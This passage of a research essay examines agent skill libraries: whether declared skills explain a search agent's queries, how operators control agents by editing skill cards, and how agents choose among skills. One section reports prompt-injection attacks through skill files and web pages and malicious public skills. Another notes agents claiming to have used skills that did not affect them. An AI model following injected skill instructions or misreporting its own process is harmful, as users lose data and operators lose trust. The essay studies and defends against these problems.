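A more serious problem is that the judge can determine whether a search step was necessary to the answer, but not whether the agent needed the card to take that step. On the question about Maria Luisa of Savoy's father-in-law, the search that identified her husband as Philip V was necessary, so a careful judge would credit the kinship card. But the Search-R1 agent made the same search with no card, which the judge can't discover from the single run it is given. The judge model in *Skill Use or Skill Theater?* had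 the same limitation, and the skill mattered no more often in the runs the judge picked than in the rest.

Hu and colleagues also removed one group of cards at a time and ran the agent again, and accuracy generally fell. This intervention is better evidence of a causal role than Rescue is. However, removing a group also removes its names from the index, so the fall could come partly from the missing names. The result is also an average over many questions, so a developer can't use it to tell whether the card named in a particular log entry affected that query.

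### Whether it helps to name the skill first

SearchSkill and BACKTRACE collect skill names at different times. A SearchSkill agent names a skill before writing the query, and the name determines which card the program loads. BACKTRACE collects names after the answer is finished, when they can no longer affect it. So even if agents in BACKTRACE credit skills almost automatically, that may not justify dismissing the names in SearchSkill's log as meaningless.

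This reply is somewhat persuasive. A SearchSkill agent also chooses among 20 names, so its choice carries more information than the nearly constant "yes" that BACKTRACE received about a supplied skill. If the log shows a comparison skill for one question and a kinship skill for another, the agent has at least classified the two questions differently.

But the reply doesn't establish that the card influenced the query. The agents in BACKTRACE also saw the skill before they answered, yet for most of the models, removing it changed fewer than 40 per cent of answers, so having the text in context early is evidently not enough. The timing of the request doesn't explain why agents claimed to have used skills so often, either. When BACKTRACE had them give the answer and the list of skills in a single response, the claims stayed at 98 to 100 per cent. That test doesn't reproduce SearchSkill, though,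 because the names still had no effect on what the agent read.

SearchSkill's training gives another reason to be cautious about assuming that the named skill shaped the query. Hu and colleagues kept only example runs in which the declared skill fitted the action, so the student learned which names go with which queries. Suppose the mayor question alone already makes "most populous city in the United States" a very likely first query. The student would still write "relation-chain-decomposition" before it, because that name came before similar queries in training. The name would match the query even if the skill's card contributed nothing.

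Accuracy fell when Hu and colleagues removed the text of the cards, so the text must affect some runs. We can reasonably treat the log as a reliable record of what the agent loaded and a fair guide to the kind of search it was attempting, but not yet as an explanation of any one query.

### A parallel from image classifiers

Researchers met a similar problem with concept bottleneck models. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) trained classifiers to predict human-readable concepts and then make the final prediction from those concepts alone. One model graded arthritis from knee X-rays using ten clinical concepts, including bone spurs. A radiologist who saw that a supposed bone spur was an artefact could correct that value and see how the grade changed. The models were about as accurate as ordinary ones on this task.

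The concepts carried more information than their names suggested. Margeloiu, Ashman and Bhatt (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, found that the concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the input. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a model to recognise two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", on images of handwritten digits that included no fours or fives. A second model then had to tell odd digits from even ones using only those two outputs. Its accuracy should have been 50 per cent, but it was 69 per cent. The outputs were probabilities, and small differences between them carried information about the shape of each digit. Researchers call this information leakage, and *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) warns that it hides the model's reasoning from the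 people overseeing it.

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes one response to leakage, which is to turn each concept into a yes or no before the final prediction. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even this may not stop leakage completely. SearchSkill's names are already discrete, and a single choice among 20 names can carry at most $\log_2 20$, or about 4.3 bits, so little can leak through the name itself.

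SearchSkill's weak point is that the agent sees the question and all the retrieved passages, as well as the card, when it writes a query. In a concept bottleneck model, the final prediction can't use the image directly. Koh and colleagues call such a direct route from the input a side channel, and point out that it prevents anyone from intervening on a single concept in isolation. A search agent needs this route because no card contains a name like "Philip V". Since the query will always depend partly on the question and passages, the useful question is how much the card adds.

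### A swap test for a trained search agent

Applying BACKTRACE's two swaps to SearchSkill could show whether a skill's name tells you what the agent did. Hu and colleagues removed cards but did not swap them. The experiment needs only the already trained agent, the finished library and pairs of cards that call for visibly different queries.

The mayor question provides a suitable pair. Relation-chain-decomposition has the agent follow one link at a time, which leads to a query about the most populous city. Multi-constraint-query-anchoring has it combine several rare clues in one query, which would lead to something close to the original question. The program would let the agent select relation-chain-decomposition as usual, and then change what it sees:

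- In the name swap, the program shows the relation-chain text under the name "multi-constraint-query-anchoring".
- In the content swap, it shows the multi-constraint text under the name "relation-chain-decomposition".

In both cases, the program would have to edit the agent's selection to match the displayed name and fill in the second name before the query, because otherwise the agent's original choice would remain in its context. With these changes, the result would show what the query depends on.

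| If the query depends on | Name swap produces | Content swap produces |
|---|---|---|
| The card's text | A query for the city alone | A combined query |
| The skill's name | A combined query | A query for the city alone |
| The question and trained habits | A query for the city alone | A query for the city alone |

The first search is the best place to compare runs, because their histories will differ after that. *Counterfactual Trace Auditing of LLM Agent Skills* also found 84 per cent of its differences in the first two phases of a run, before validation and debugging. With 725 questions, an effect on 20 per cent of first queries would have a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, so the experiment could detect fairly small effects. The agent should then finish each run to show whether the answer also changed.

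Two controls would guard against BACKTRACE's problem with unsettled models. Paraphrasing the card would show how often queries change when the advice stays the same, and replacing it with irrelevant text of equal length would show the effect of the replacement itself. The people or programs that classify the queries should do so without access to which condition produced them.

BACKTRACE's results suggest that the queries would follow the card's text, but SearchSkill's training gives good reason to expect otherwise. The models in BACKTRACE had no training on its skills, so they could learn the procedure only by reading it. SearchSkill's student was trained on names and cards that always matched, so once it had learned what "relation-chain-decomposition" meant, it could have ignored the card without doing worse in training. If the query followed the name, the log would still be informative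 about the agent's behaviour, but the card would mostly describe that behaviour rather than direct it. Running the same swaps on an untrained Qwen model with the library in its prompt would show whether training had caused this.

### Predicting the action from the card

The predictive claim has been tested least, and it clearly fails in one printed run. The agent declared the answer-grounding-check skill when it had no date of death for Olaf Everson. A person who had read that skill's card would expect the agent to search again, or at least not to answer, but it answered.

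Evidence from other kinds of task suggests that such failures are fairly common. *Skill-Use* (2026) scores agents on whether they open the relevant skill, follow its procedure and avoid the operations it forbids. Across 177 tasks and 79 real skills, the best combination of model and software scored 0.613 out of 1 on the three measures combined. Since that score also falls when an agent never opens the skill, it understates how well agents follow the skills they do open. *Demystifying Agent Skills* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared matched runs and classified 10.0 per cent of those with skills as cases where the agent misapplied or ignored the guidance. It also found that using the exact skill assigned to a task was neither sufficient nor necessary for success. In *Skill Following* (Cho and Park, 2026), some models did worse on the tasks for which they had retrieved a skill.

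An agent can also follow a skill in a way its author did not foresee. In the software audit, only one task had a lower pass rate with the skill than without it, at 80 per cent compared with 100. The skill ended with a step to commit and document the work. The agent did that and stopped, whereas the agent without the skill went on to validate its work, a step the tests depended on. The skill probably caused the failure, but a reviewer who read it beforehand would have seen an ordinary closing step. None of the audit's five rules detected the problem either. SearchSkill's cards carry a similar risk, because each contains a rule for when to answer.

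A simple, direct test would show people a question, the history so far and several possible next queries, and ask them to pick the one the agent wrote. Half would also see the selected card. The difference in accuracy between the two groups would measure how much the card helps people predict the query beyond what they can infer from the question and history. The kinship card would probably help a lot, since it specifies which relative to look up first. The grounding card would probably help much less, because the agent writes nothing down while it checks, and its next visible action is usually the answer.

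## What an operator can control by editing the library

An operator, meaning whoever runs the agent, controls it through the library when changing the library predictably changes the agent's behaviour, with no retraining. Suppose a company runs a trained SearchSkill agent over its own documents, and the agent keeps quoting travel policies that the company has replaced. The operator adds a card to the library with an instruction to look in the policy register before quoting any policy. If the agent then checks the register on policy questions and otherwise behaves as before, the operator has controlled it through the library.

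The program that runs the agent can guarantee which cards the agent can read, but not what the agent does after reading them. How much control a library gives therefore depends on how closely the agent follows the cards.

### The same change in the weights

Changing a skill that exists only in the weights requires retraining, so Li says such edits happen on "a training timescale". Hu and colleagues took 6 to 10 hours to generate and check the teacher's runs, about 1.2 hours to train the 7-billion-parameter model, and 2 to 4 hours to evaluate it. A change that needed all three steps would take roughly 9 to 15 hours, though one that affected only a few runs would take less. An operator who edits a card saves the time spent on generating data and training, but should still evaluate the agent afterwards.

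| Change | In the library | If the skill is only in the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Add a procedure | Write a card | Produce runs that demonstrate it, and retrain |
| Rewrite it | Edit the card | Find and replace the runs that show the old version, and retrain |
| Delete it | Remove the card | Retrain without those runs, or train against the behaviour |
| Limit when the agent uses it | Edit the card's conditions, or have the program withhold it | Train on cases where it applies and cases where it doesn't |
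| Limit who can use it | Restrict access to the card | Keep separate weights for each group of users |
| Restore an earlier version | Reload the old text | Reload the old weights, which also undoes every other change since |

Retraining can also change answers the operator was happy with. When Hu and colleagues gave the SearchSkill agent its short round of reward training, it made fewer searches, as intended. But 7.6 per cent of its answers to multi-hop questions went from right to wrong, and 6.5 per cent from wrong to right. The reward had several aims, so this wasn't a precise edit, but the operator would still have had to recheck every kind of question.

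### Whether the agent reads the card

Editing a card has no effect on an agent that never opens it. By default, agents in *OpenSkillEval* opened the skill file in only about half of runs, and Claude Opus 4.6, one of the strongest models tested, did so in about 20 per cent.

An explicit instruction to use the skill roughly doubled the average, and agents also opened the file earlier in the run. Claude Opus 4.6 still opened it in fewer than half of the chart and report tasks, compared with over 95 per cent of the slide tasks. It seems to consult a skill when it expects to need one. This may be sensible for the task, but it means an operator's corrections to the file can go unread. Agents that had read the skill still skipped some of its steps and occasionally did the opposite of its instructions.

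Developers can largely solve the problem of unread skills by changing the surrounding software. In *Learning by Doing*, agents had an index of skills in the system prompt and a tool for reading them, and they read at least one skill in 93 to 100 per cent of runs. SearchSkill goes further by loading a card before every action, though an edited card can still go unread if the agent selects a different one.

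### Adding a card

The best evidence on adding instructions comes from programming. In *Agent Skill Evolution*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected real revisions of skill files in which a maintainer had added a rule about a specific command, file or identifier. For each rule, a model wrote a request that needed the rule but didn't mention it. Other models then answered the request with the old file and with the new one, and a program checked whether each answer contained the command or file name.

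In one revision, the maintainer of a note-organising skill added an instruction to read a project index first. Sixteen open-weight models gave five answers each. None of the 80 answers mentioned the index when the models had the old skill file, and 43 did when they had the new one. Across 300 such rules, compliance rose from about 25 to 66 per cent, and it rose for every model.

A model could pass this check by repeating a file name it had seen. Wang and colleagues therefore tried a sentence that mentioned the name without stating the rule, and compliance was 15 points higher when the rule was stated. They also had four agents carry out 80 tasks in a sandbox, where the agents took the required action 23 points more often with the new file. For three of the agents, people who didn't know which version was in use judged the finished work correct 10 points more often with the new file. An added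 rule therefore seems to give more control over what an agent does than over whether it succeeds.

The 23-point gain fell to 12 points when the agents had to decide for themselves whether to open the file. Models also used the new rule's command or file 2 to 6 points more often than before on requests that didn't need the rule.

Most of the benefit came from rules about things the old file had never mentioned. When the old file already mentioned the command or file, compliance rose by only 8 points. The policy-register card should therefore work fairly well, because no model could infer that the company keeps a register. Another card of general advice about careful searching would probably help much less.

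A trained SearchSkill agent might also ignore a new card and keep selecting "single-entity-relation-lookup" for policy questions, because it was trained to choose among 20 names. Hu and colleagues don't report adding a twenty-first after training.

### Rewriting a card

Rewording alone seems to do little. Wang and colleagues looked at revisions that changed the prose or examples around a rule but not the rule itself. These raised compliance with the rule by 1.7 points on average, compared with 57 points from having the skill file at all. Operators can therefore tidy a card without much risk to its rules, but better prose probably won't make an agent follow a rule it has been ignoring. The SearchSkill agent answered without Olaf Everson's date of death even though the grounding card already included a check of both sides of a comparison, so wording that check more sternly might not have helped.

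Changing a skill's procedure can greatly affect how much the skill helps. In *Skill Use or Skill Theater?*, putting a different procedure under the same name removed nearly all the benefit for the two models that the skill had helped most. *Learning by Doing* describes an accidental example. Two versions of a task needed opposite rules, one for items a user had "liked and downloaded" and the other for items "liked or downloaded". The system merged the two versions into one skill and kept only one rule, and two of the nine agent configurations then did worse on that group of tasks with skills than without. A person who read the skill could correct this by changing one word or splitting the skill in two.

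A rewrite can also affect tasks it wasn't meant for. *SkillFocus* (2026) compared the effects of an edit on its target tasks and on other tasks. An edit about writing formulas in the right spreadsheet cells raised the score by 46.1 points on its 89 target tasks and by 16.1 on 31 others. Another, about ending sentences with an emoji, made no difference to its three target tasks but raised the score on 86 others by 8.1 points. On SearchQA, the set closest to SearchSkill's questions, an edit about giving the type of answer requested raised the score on 93 target questions by 1.1 points, a net change of one question. These side effects were helpful or neutral, but an operator who hadn't predicted them didn't control them.

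### Deleting a card

Deleting a concrete rule from a skill file makes an agent follow it less, though the effect is smaller than that of adding one. When Wang and colleagues removed a rule, compliance fell by 27 to 33 points, about three quarters of the gain from adding one. The drop depended on what the agent could still learn elsewhere. In a small sample, compliance fell 12 points for rules that duplicated another part of the file and 58 points for rules that the maintainer had replaced with something different.

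When Hu and colleagues removed one category of cards at a time from a trained search agent, its accuracy generally fell. Removing cards therefore changes what such an agent achieves, without retraining.

That is weaker than control, because an operator can't tell from a fall in accuracy which behaviour changed. An operator who deletes the comparison cards would want to know whether the agent had stopped looking up the same attribute for both things, and whether it still handled chains as before. Hu and colleagues also removed whole categories, but an operator will more often want to remove one card.

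An operator may delete conflict-check, the card that calls for another search when passages disagree, because the extra searches cost too much. The program then removes the card from the index, so the agent can no longer load it. But the agent has already trained on runs in which the teacher searched again after finding conflicting passages, and that habit remains in the weights.

If an operator removes "conflict-check" from the index, the agent might answer at once the next time two passages disagree, as the operator wanted. It might instead select "bridge-disambiguate-then-hop" and write much the same query as before. It might even write "conflict-check" anyway, since it invented skill names when Hu and colleagues emptied the library. In either of the last two cases, the operator would spend as much on search as before.

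*How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills* (2026) gives a reason to expect little change. It separated skill content within a model's "prior", roughly what the model would have written by itself, from the rest. Deleting content outside the prior lowered the pass rate by 4.6 points, while deleting a similar amount of other content raised it by 0.6 points. Searching again when sources disagree is the kind of advice a capable model would write unprompted, and SearchSkill's student was also trained to do it. Deleting the policy-register card would probably have a much larger effect.

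To find out, the operator could collect questions on which the retrieved passages disagree, run the agent on them with and without the card, and compare how often it searches again to settle the disagreement. If that rate only falls from 60 to 55 per cent without the card, deletion has barely worked.

Replacing the card with an opposite instruction, such as "answer from the more recent passage without searching again", may be a better way to stop the habit. Wang and colleagues have less evidence for this, because their automatic check excluded many prohibitions and conditional rules. A firm limit on the number of searches would certainly work, because the program enforces it, but it would also block searches the operator wanted to keep.

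### Limiting when the agent uses a skill

An operator can narrow the "When" field on each SearchSkill card. The field is only advice, however, and several newer systems add a separate check.

*SkillHarness* (Chen, Yi and colleagues, 2026) builds a skill library for agents that operate a computer. The agent practises on tasks, and a model turns its runs into skills. Each skill stores the actions that worked, lessons from failures, and "risk guards", which are conditions derived from violations of a safety policy. A guard might require the agent to confirm the user's consent before submitting data. At each step, a planning model checks the guards against the screen and withholds the skill's stored actions if the situation doesn't meet the guards' conditions.

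Manual review found that 1 of SkillHarness's 46 learned skills broke the safety policy, compared with 17 of 39 for SkillWeaver and 12 of 16 for ASI, two earlier methods for learning skills. Chen and colleagues also tested agents on web pages containing malicious instructions. Attacks succeeded 16.7 per cent of the time against an agent with no skills and 1.2 per cent against SkillHarness. Without the learned limits, SkillHarness's rate rose to 10.8 per cent, which is good evidence that the limits themselves had an effect.

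The operator controls this system through the safety policy, since the system stores guards only if there is one. The guards also depend on a model that can apply them. With one 8-billion-parameter model, attacks succeeded 31.8 per cent of the time. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that kinds of attack the agent never met while learning can still succeed.

In *SkillsVote*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) apply their check before the agent starts. A separate agent searches the library, reads the candidates, and passes on a small set of skills with a short guide to using them. They tested this on 30 hard command-line tasks, totalling the gains on tasks where skills helped separately from the losses on tasks where they hurt. The table gives both totals in percentage points, compared with using no skills.

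| Library | All skills available | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| Built during the test | +3.3 / −6.7 | +6.0 / −6.0 |
| Built beforehand from older tasks | +11.3 / −3.3 | +15.3 / −2.0 |

Most of the improvement from selection came from larger gains, although Liu and colleagues present it as a filter against harmful skills. With the library built during the test, losses fell only from 6.7 to 6.0 points. Selection seems useful for finding good skills but less dependable for keeping harmful ones from the agent.

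*Learning by Doing*, Zep AI's account of its own service, describes a search that enforces eligibility rules in ordinary code. The search considers only active skills whose stated tools and environment match the request. It excludes skills that are awaiting approval, retired, or in conflict with newer evidence, however closely they match the request's wording.

Eligible skills then rank partly by their record. The search weight is

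$$w = \frac{k \cdot \frac{n}{n+1} + s}{k + t}$$

where $n$ is the number of independent successes behind the skill, $t$ is the number of later uses with a verified result, $s$ is how many of those succeeded, and $k$ sets how much the original evidence counts. If $k = 4$ and one success supports the skill, its weight starts at 0.5. Four failures reduce it to 0.25, and four successes would have raised it to 0.75. A maintenance job can also retire newly admitted skills that agents don't use.

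These rules are sensible, but the results in *Learning by Doing* hardly test them. Skills raised the pass rate in all 26 of its main comparisons, by 4.5 to 18.8 points. The agents in those experiments chose from a fixed index and never called the search function, so the filters, ranking and retirement rules were not used.

### Limiting who can use a skill, and restoring an old version

In Zep's service, every skill belongs to a namespace, and an agent can search only its own. A person has to approve any copy to another namespace. The company in the earlier example could give its personnel department's agent a card about confidential files and keep the card from every other department's agent. There is little reason to doubt that this works, since it is ordinary access control. But it doesn't restrict behaviour a model has learned in training. If the company had trained one model on runs that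 used the confidential card, every department with access to that model might get some of the behaviour.

The service also keeps every version of a skill, and restoring an old one creates a new version with the old contents. SearchSkill's library is a text file, so any version-control program could do the same. Restoring an old version should be the most predictable change an operator can make. Hu and colleagues evaluate their agent with greedy decoding, in which the model always writes its most probable next word. If the weights, the retriever and the rest of the library are unchanged, the old card produces the old prompts, and the agent should repeat its old actions apart from small numerical differences. This no longer holds after the model is retrained, which is a problem for systems that revise skills during reinforcement learning.

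### Careless and hostile authors

Anyone else who can edit the library can steer the agent too. A growing literature studies this danger, including *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), a large empirical study of security vulnerabilities in agent skills. *Learning by Doing* cites an experiment in which attacks through skill files succeeded up to 80 per cent of the time against leading models, and a survey that found 157 malicious skills among 98,380 public ones.

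Skills can make an agent less safe even when nobody intends it. In one of Chen and colleagues' comparisons, attacks succeeded 20 per cent of the time against an agent with no skills, and between 67.5 and 77.5 per cent of the time when the agent had skills that ASI had learned from successful runs.

A skill library can be easier to corrupt than a model, because an attacker may need only permission to edit a file. Corrupting training data would do damage that is harder to find and undo, but it requires access to the model's training. A library that gives the operator more control therefore needs stricter rules about who can change it. Zep's service scans new skills for suspicious instructions and can require approval from an authenticated person, although approval is automatic by default. *Learning by Doing* reports no test of these defences against an attacker.

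SearchSkill's cards carry less risk than skills with code attached, because they can affect only searches and answers. A bad card could still do harm by leading the agent to trust a particular website or send confidential details to an outside search engine.

### Which levers work

The evidence is strongest that adding or deleting a concrete rule changes an agent's behaviour, at least for programming agents that hadn't trained on the skill. A direct test also supports learned limits on unsafe use, while results for selecting skills in advance are mixed. An operator can rely on access limits and version restoration to control which text the agent sees, because that follows from how the software works. Their effect on behaviour is plausible but largely unmeasured, as is the effect of Zep's filters and retirement rules.

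Deletion is the only one of these controls with a published test on a search agent trained on its own library, and that test removed whole categories and measured accuracy. An operator can reasonably expect such an agent to respond to a new card that contains something it couldn't have known. To remove a habit the agent learned in training, the operator will probably need a contrary instruction, a limit enforced by the program, or retraining.

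## How an agent chooses among skills, and what errors cost

An operator who adds a policy-register card gains nothing from it if the agent loads a general lookup card instead. Choosing a skill, which researchers call routing, means deciding whether the agent needs one, which candidates to consider, and which of them to load.

The first decision is whether to load a skill. The agent can carry on unaided when a skill would have helped (a missed trigger), or it can load a skill it doesn't need. The second decision, which skills to shortlist, matters mostly in libraries of hundreds or thousands of skills, where a search program draws up the shortlist. If the shortlist omits the right skill, the agent can't choose it. The third decision is which of the available skills to use, and the agent can pick the wrong one even when the right one is in view.

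SearchSkill's design settles the first two decisions in advance, because the agent must name a skill before every action and its index lists all 20. The agent can still pick the wrong skill. On the Emus question, for example, it loaded a card for one hidden entity when the question had two. The design also forces the agent to load a card even when none fits.

### The trade-off in library size

With only the six seed cards, "bridge-entity-search" would have to cover in-law questions, questions with a time limit and chains of four links. These call for different searches, so the card could give only general advice. An operator who saw its name in a log would learn little about what the agent was trying to do. Growing the library in stages gives these searches separate cards, but each added card is another that the agent could choose by mistake.

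A toy model shows how the two effects can balance. All its numbers are invented. Coverage is the share of questions for which the library has a suitable card, and accuracy is how often the agent picks that card when there is one. A right pick adds 10 units of benefit and a wrong pick costs 5, so

$$\text{net gain} = \text{coverage} \times \left(\text{accuracy} \times 10 - (1 - \text{accuracy}) \times 5\right)$$

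| Cards | Coverage | Accuracy | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 4.85 |
| 20 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 6.8 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.65 | 4.5 |

The agent hardly ever picks the wrong card from a library of six, but half the questions have no card that helps. With 100 cards it picks the wrong one more than a third of the time, and the extra coverage doesn't make up for those errors. If better routing raised the agent's accuracy from 0.65 to about 0.81, the 100-card library would do as well as the 20-card one.

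In the model, the agent loads nothing when no card fits. If it instead had to load a card, as SearchSkill's agent does, and each unsuitable card also subtracted 5, the gains would be 2.35, 5.8 and 4.3, and the smallest library would become the worst. In practice, a general lookup card that doesn't fit probably subtracts less than 5.

### Similar descriptions do more damage than size

Li (2026), in *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail*, measured how accuracy falls as a library grows. (This is not the Li who surveyed the six senses of "skill".) The experiment used up to 200 simple synthetic skills, such as one for adding numbers. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini saw the full list of descriptions and a task that only one skill fitted, and had to reply with that skill's identifier. Accuracy stayed above 90 per cent with up to 20 skills and fell to about 20 per cent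 with 200. Li fitted the curve

$$\text{accuracy} \approx \frac{\alpha}{1 + (N/\kappa)^{\gamma}}$$

where $N$ is the number of skills, $\alpha$ is the accuracy in a small library, $\kappa$ is the size at which accuracy has halved, and $\gamma$ sets how steeply it falls. For GPT-4o-mini, $\kappa$ was 91.8 and $\gamma$ was 1.72. With $\alpha$ at about 0.97, the curve gives 90 per cent for 20 skills, 72 for 50, 45 for 100 and 20 for 200. Li calls this a phase transition, but these values describe a steady slide, with no obvious size at which an operator should stop adding skills.

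A bigger random library also contains more skills that resemble each other, so Li ran a second experiment to separate the effect of similarity from that of size. Li gave each base skill up to two competitors with a similar description but a different function, such as averaging numbers instead of adding them. With 20 distinct skills, both models chose correctly every time. One competitor per skill lowered accuracy by 7 to 30 per cent, and two lowered it by 17 to 63 per cent.

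Adding a competitor for every skill also doubles the library, so those figures still mix the effects of similarity and size. When the total was held at 20, accuracy was 18 to 30 per cent lower with ten pairs of similar skills than with 20 distinct skills, so at this size similarity must cause the errors. The experiment doesn't show that an agent could choose accurately among 200 distinct skills, because Li tested no more than 20.

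SearchSkill's library has several similar cards. "Relation-chain-decomposition", "sequential-hop-checkpointing" and "re-anchored-long-hop-decomposition" all have the agent work along a chain one link at a time. Li's results suggest that a model would often confuse them. Averaging numbers that should be added gives the wrong answer, but an agent that loads any of these three cards will probably start by searching for the first link. Confusion does more harm between cards that call for different queries, such as a chain card and "multi-constraint-query-anchoring".

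### Breakpoints in very large libraries

In *SkillCoach*, Zhu, Mao and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with real skill documents and far larger libraries. Models could list, search and read the skills before naming the ones they would use. The researchers scored these choices by F1, which falls when a model omits a skill the task needs or adds one the task doesn't. They started with only the right skills and kept adding distractors, which are skills that don't apply to the task.

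The paper defines two breakpoints. Degradation begins when F1 has dropped by at least 0.10 and doesn't recover in larger libraries. Collapse usually means the model chose none of the right skills on at least 80 per cent of tasks.

| Model | Distractors at degradation | Distractors at collapse |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 26–27 | 6,400–6,500 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45–46 | 35,000–35,500 |
| GPT-5.5 | 55–56 | None up to 50,000 |
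| Opus 4.7 | 194–195 | None up to 50,000 |

A fifth model, Kimi K2.6, chose poorly even without distractors and collapsed at 20,000 to 21,250.

The two models that avoided collapse were still unreliable at 50,000. GPT-5.5 chose none of the right skills on 60 per cent of tasks, and Opus 4.7 on 40 per cent. The breakpoints are also less exact than they look. Zhu and colleagues' failure rates at these sizes are all multiples of 10 per cent, which suggests a small set of tasks, so one unlucky distractor could shift a breakpoint considerably.

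Similarity mattered here too. With 50 distractors, GPT-5.5 scored 0.84 when they were unrelated to the task and 0.59 when they closely resembled the right skill. For Opus 4.7 the scores were 0.87 and 0.71.

Small models can struggle with far fewer than 50 skills. In another test, Zhu and colleagues had agents carry out whole tasks, first with only the right skills and then with five distractors added, three of them similar. The selection score of Qwen3.5-9B, the closest in size to SearchSkill's student, fell from 92 to 44 per cent. Its success rate fell only from 18 to 14 per cent, but it was already low, so the results for Gemini 3.1 Pro are more informative. Gemini's selection score fell from 98 to 78 per cent, while its success rate fell only from 72 to 70 per cent. An agent that reads both the right skill and a distractor loses selection points but can still finish the task.

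### Skills that the agent never opens

Li's models had to name a skill, so their only possible error was to name the wrong one. Agents that may also decline to use a skill tend to fail differently. *Skill-Use* tested models with libraries of 1, 10, 20 and 30 skills, each containing the right skill, with any others chosen at random. Performance dropped between 1 skill and 10, most of all for weaker models, and changed little after that. In the larger libraries, most failures were runs in which the model opened no skill. Wrong picks were rare and mainly involved skills with broad descriptions, such as "software-architecture".

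Wrong picks may be rare partly because random distractors seldom resemble the right skill. This does not explain the missed triggers, since a model that can tell skills apart should still open the one it needs.

Ye, Jiang and Guo (2026) found in *SKILLBROWSER* that a model can recognise the right skill for a task and still not open it. When the list of descriptions grew from 4 to 32, the share of medical calculation tasks on which Qwen3-8B loaded the right skill fell from 76.1 to 48.7 per cent, and its accuracy fell from 68.6 to 58.6 per cent. But in a separate test with 16 descriptions, Qwen3-8B and a stronger model identified the right skill 93 to 100 per cent of the time. Both could evidently match a task to a skill, so the difficulty was probably in judging that they needed one.

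Agents also make the opposite error of using a skill when the task doesn't need it. *Skill-Use* includes 53 tasks that share a topic with a skill but don't need its procedure, such as a request for a document about the skill's subject. Among six models, those that used skills best on suitable tasks tended to be worse at avoiding them on these 53. Six models are too few to establish a general rule, but the result suggests that pushing an agent to use skills more often will also increase needless use.

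In *Skill-Use*, too, some failures came after the model had opened the right skill. In runs where it did so, even the best combination of model and software met only 64 per cent of the skill's requirements, weighted by importance.

SearchSkill requires the agent to select a skill, which seems worthwhile for a search agent. An unnecessary skill card adds some reading time, and the library includes general cards for simple lookups. The same rule would be more wasteful for a general-purpose assistant, because many of its tasks need no skill.

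### Searching through full skill texts

Most agents choose skills by name and short description, which may leave out the detail that separates one skill from another. SkillRouter, a 2026 system for libraries of about 80,000 skills, searches each skill's full text instead. According to the summary of its results in *Comparative Approaches to Agent Retrieval over Large Skill Libraries* (Kolluru and Sportsman, 2026), leaving out the body of the skills lowered accuracy by 29 to 44 points across the search methods tested, and the full system ranked the right skill first 74.0 per cent of the time.

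SkillRouter uses two small models, one to shortlist skills and one to reorder the shortlist. *The Router Within* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested it on other libraries. On a library made up largely of procedural web pages, the shortlisting model did worse than plain keyword matching, presumably because the pages differed from the model's training data.

Full text doesn't help every search program. Kolluru and Sportsman report that colleagues at their company got worse results with full text, using a search model that reads only about 256 tokens at a time. Li found that adding long instructions to the list of skills made no measurable difference to selection, though those instructions were templates with little to distinguish one skill from another.

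SearchSkill's agent chooses skills from a short index, and it could plausibly choose better if it saw the full cards. There are only 20 cards, so a developer could put them all in the context and check whether selection improves. The agent would need retraining, or at least some practice, because it has only chosen from the index.

### Following links between skills

Searching for skills that resemble a task can miss others the task depends on. A request to solve an engineering problem, for example, may match a solver but not the file converter that must run first. *Graph-of-Skills* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) links two skills when one produces the other's input. At run time, the program finds a few skills that match the task, then spreads relevance along the links, mostly backwards from a skill to its prerequisites. It returns up to eight skills, within a length limit.

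On the SkillsBench tasks, with a library of 1,000 skills, GPT-5.2 Codex had an average reward of 27.4 with the whole library available, 21.5 with skills chosen by similarity alone, and 34.4 with the graph, which also cut the number of tokens by 56.7 per cent. Following the links forwards lowered the reward by 9.1 points, more than removing the graph did. The gain therefore seems to come from finding prerequisites.

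Kolluru and Sportsman also built a graph, over 690 skills, but it made retrieval worse. They compared two ways of choosing a six-skill shortlist, using 117 realistic requests that each had one correct skill. Six results from an ordinary search program included the correct skill 74.4 per cent of the time. The top result plus five of its neighbours in the graph included it 63.2 per cent of the time.

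How the links were chosen explains most of this. For each new skill, a program found the eight skills with the most similar descriptions, and a language model then labelled the relations among them, so the model was given only pairs that the similarity measure had already put together. Similarity had already connected 98.6 per cent of the pairs the model linked. In 22 of 30 cases where the search missed the right skill, the graph had no path of three links or fewer from the top result to the right skill.

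*Graph-of-Skills* takes many of its links from inputs and outputs, which carry information that similarity lacks. It also looks for a set of skills that work together, while Kolluru and Sportsman scored whether one particular skill appeared. The two results are compatible, and a graph seems worth building when skills depend on one another in ways their descriptions don't reveal. SearchSkill's cards mostly don't have such dependencies. For example, an agent can follow the kinship card without loading another card first. The index is also short enough to read in full.

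Kolluru and Sportsman's warning about test questions is more useful for a small library. They first wrote 37 requests themselves while reading the skill descriptions. Keyword search put the right skill in its top five for 94.6 per cent of these, but for only 50.4 per cent of the 117 requests that other people wrote to avoid echoing the descriptions. An operator who writes test questions for a new card while looking at it will probably also overestimate how often search finds the card.

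### Searching when a need arises

Ye and colleagues let the agent decide when to look for a skill. The agent has one permanent skill, which explains how to search a library of 26,262 others. If it gets stuck, it writes a query describing the ability it lacks, and the system returns the best matches. Searching with the user's original request instead requires predicting what the agent will need before it starts work.

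Searching on demand beat searching once at the start in 23 of 30 comparisons across five models and six sets of tasks. Both methods used the same search program. The gains were largest on ToolQA, a set of questions that agents answer by querying databases and other tools. The models scored 43 to 61 per cent on ToolQA with search on demand and 17 to 39 per cent with a single search at the start.

Their results also show how much each kind of error in the first decision lowers the success rate. Ye and colleagues selected tasks that a model had solved both with no skill and with the right one. When the program inserted skills from an initial search anyway, Qwen3-8B solved 85.4 per cent of these tasks, compared with 95.2 per cent when it could decide for itself. The difference was between 3 and 5 points for the other four models.

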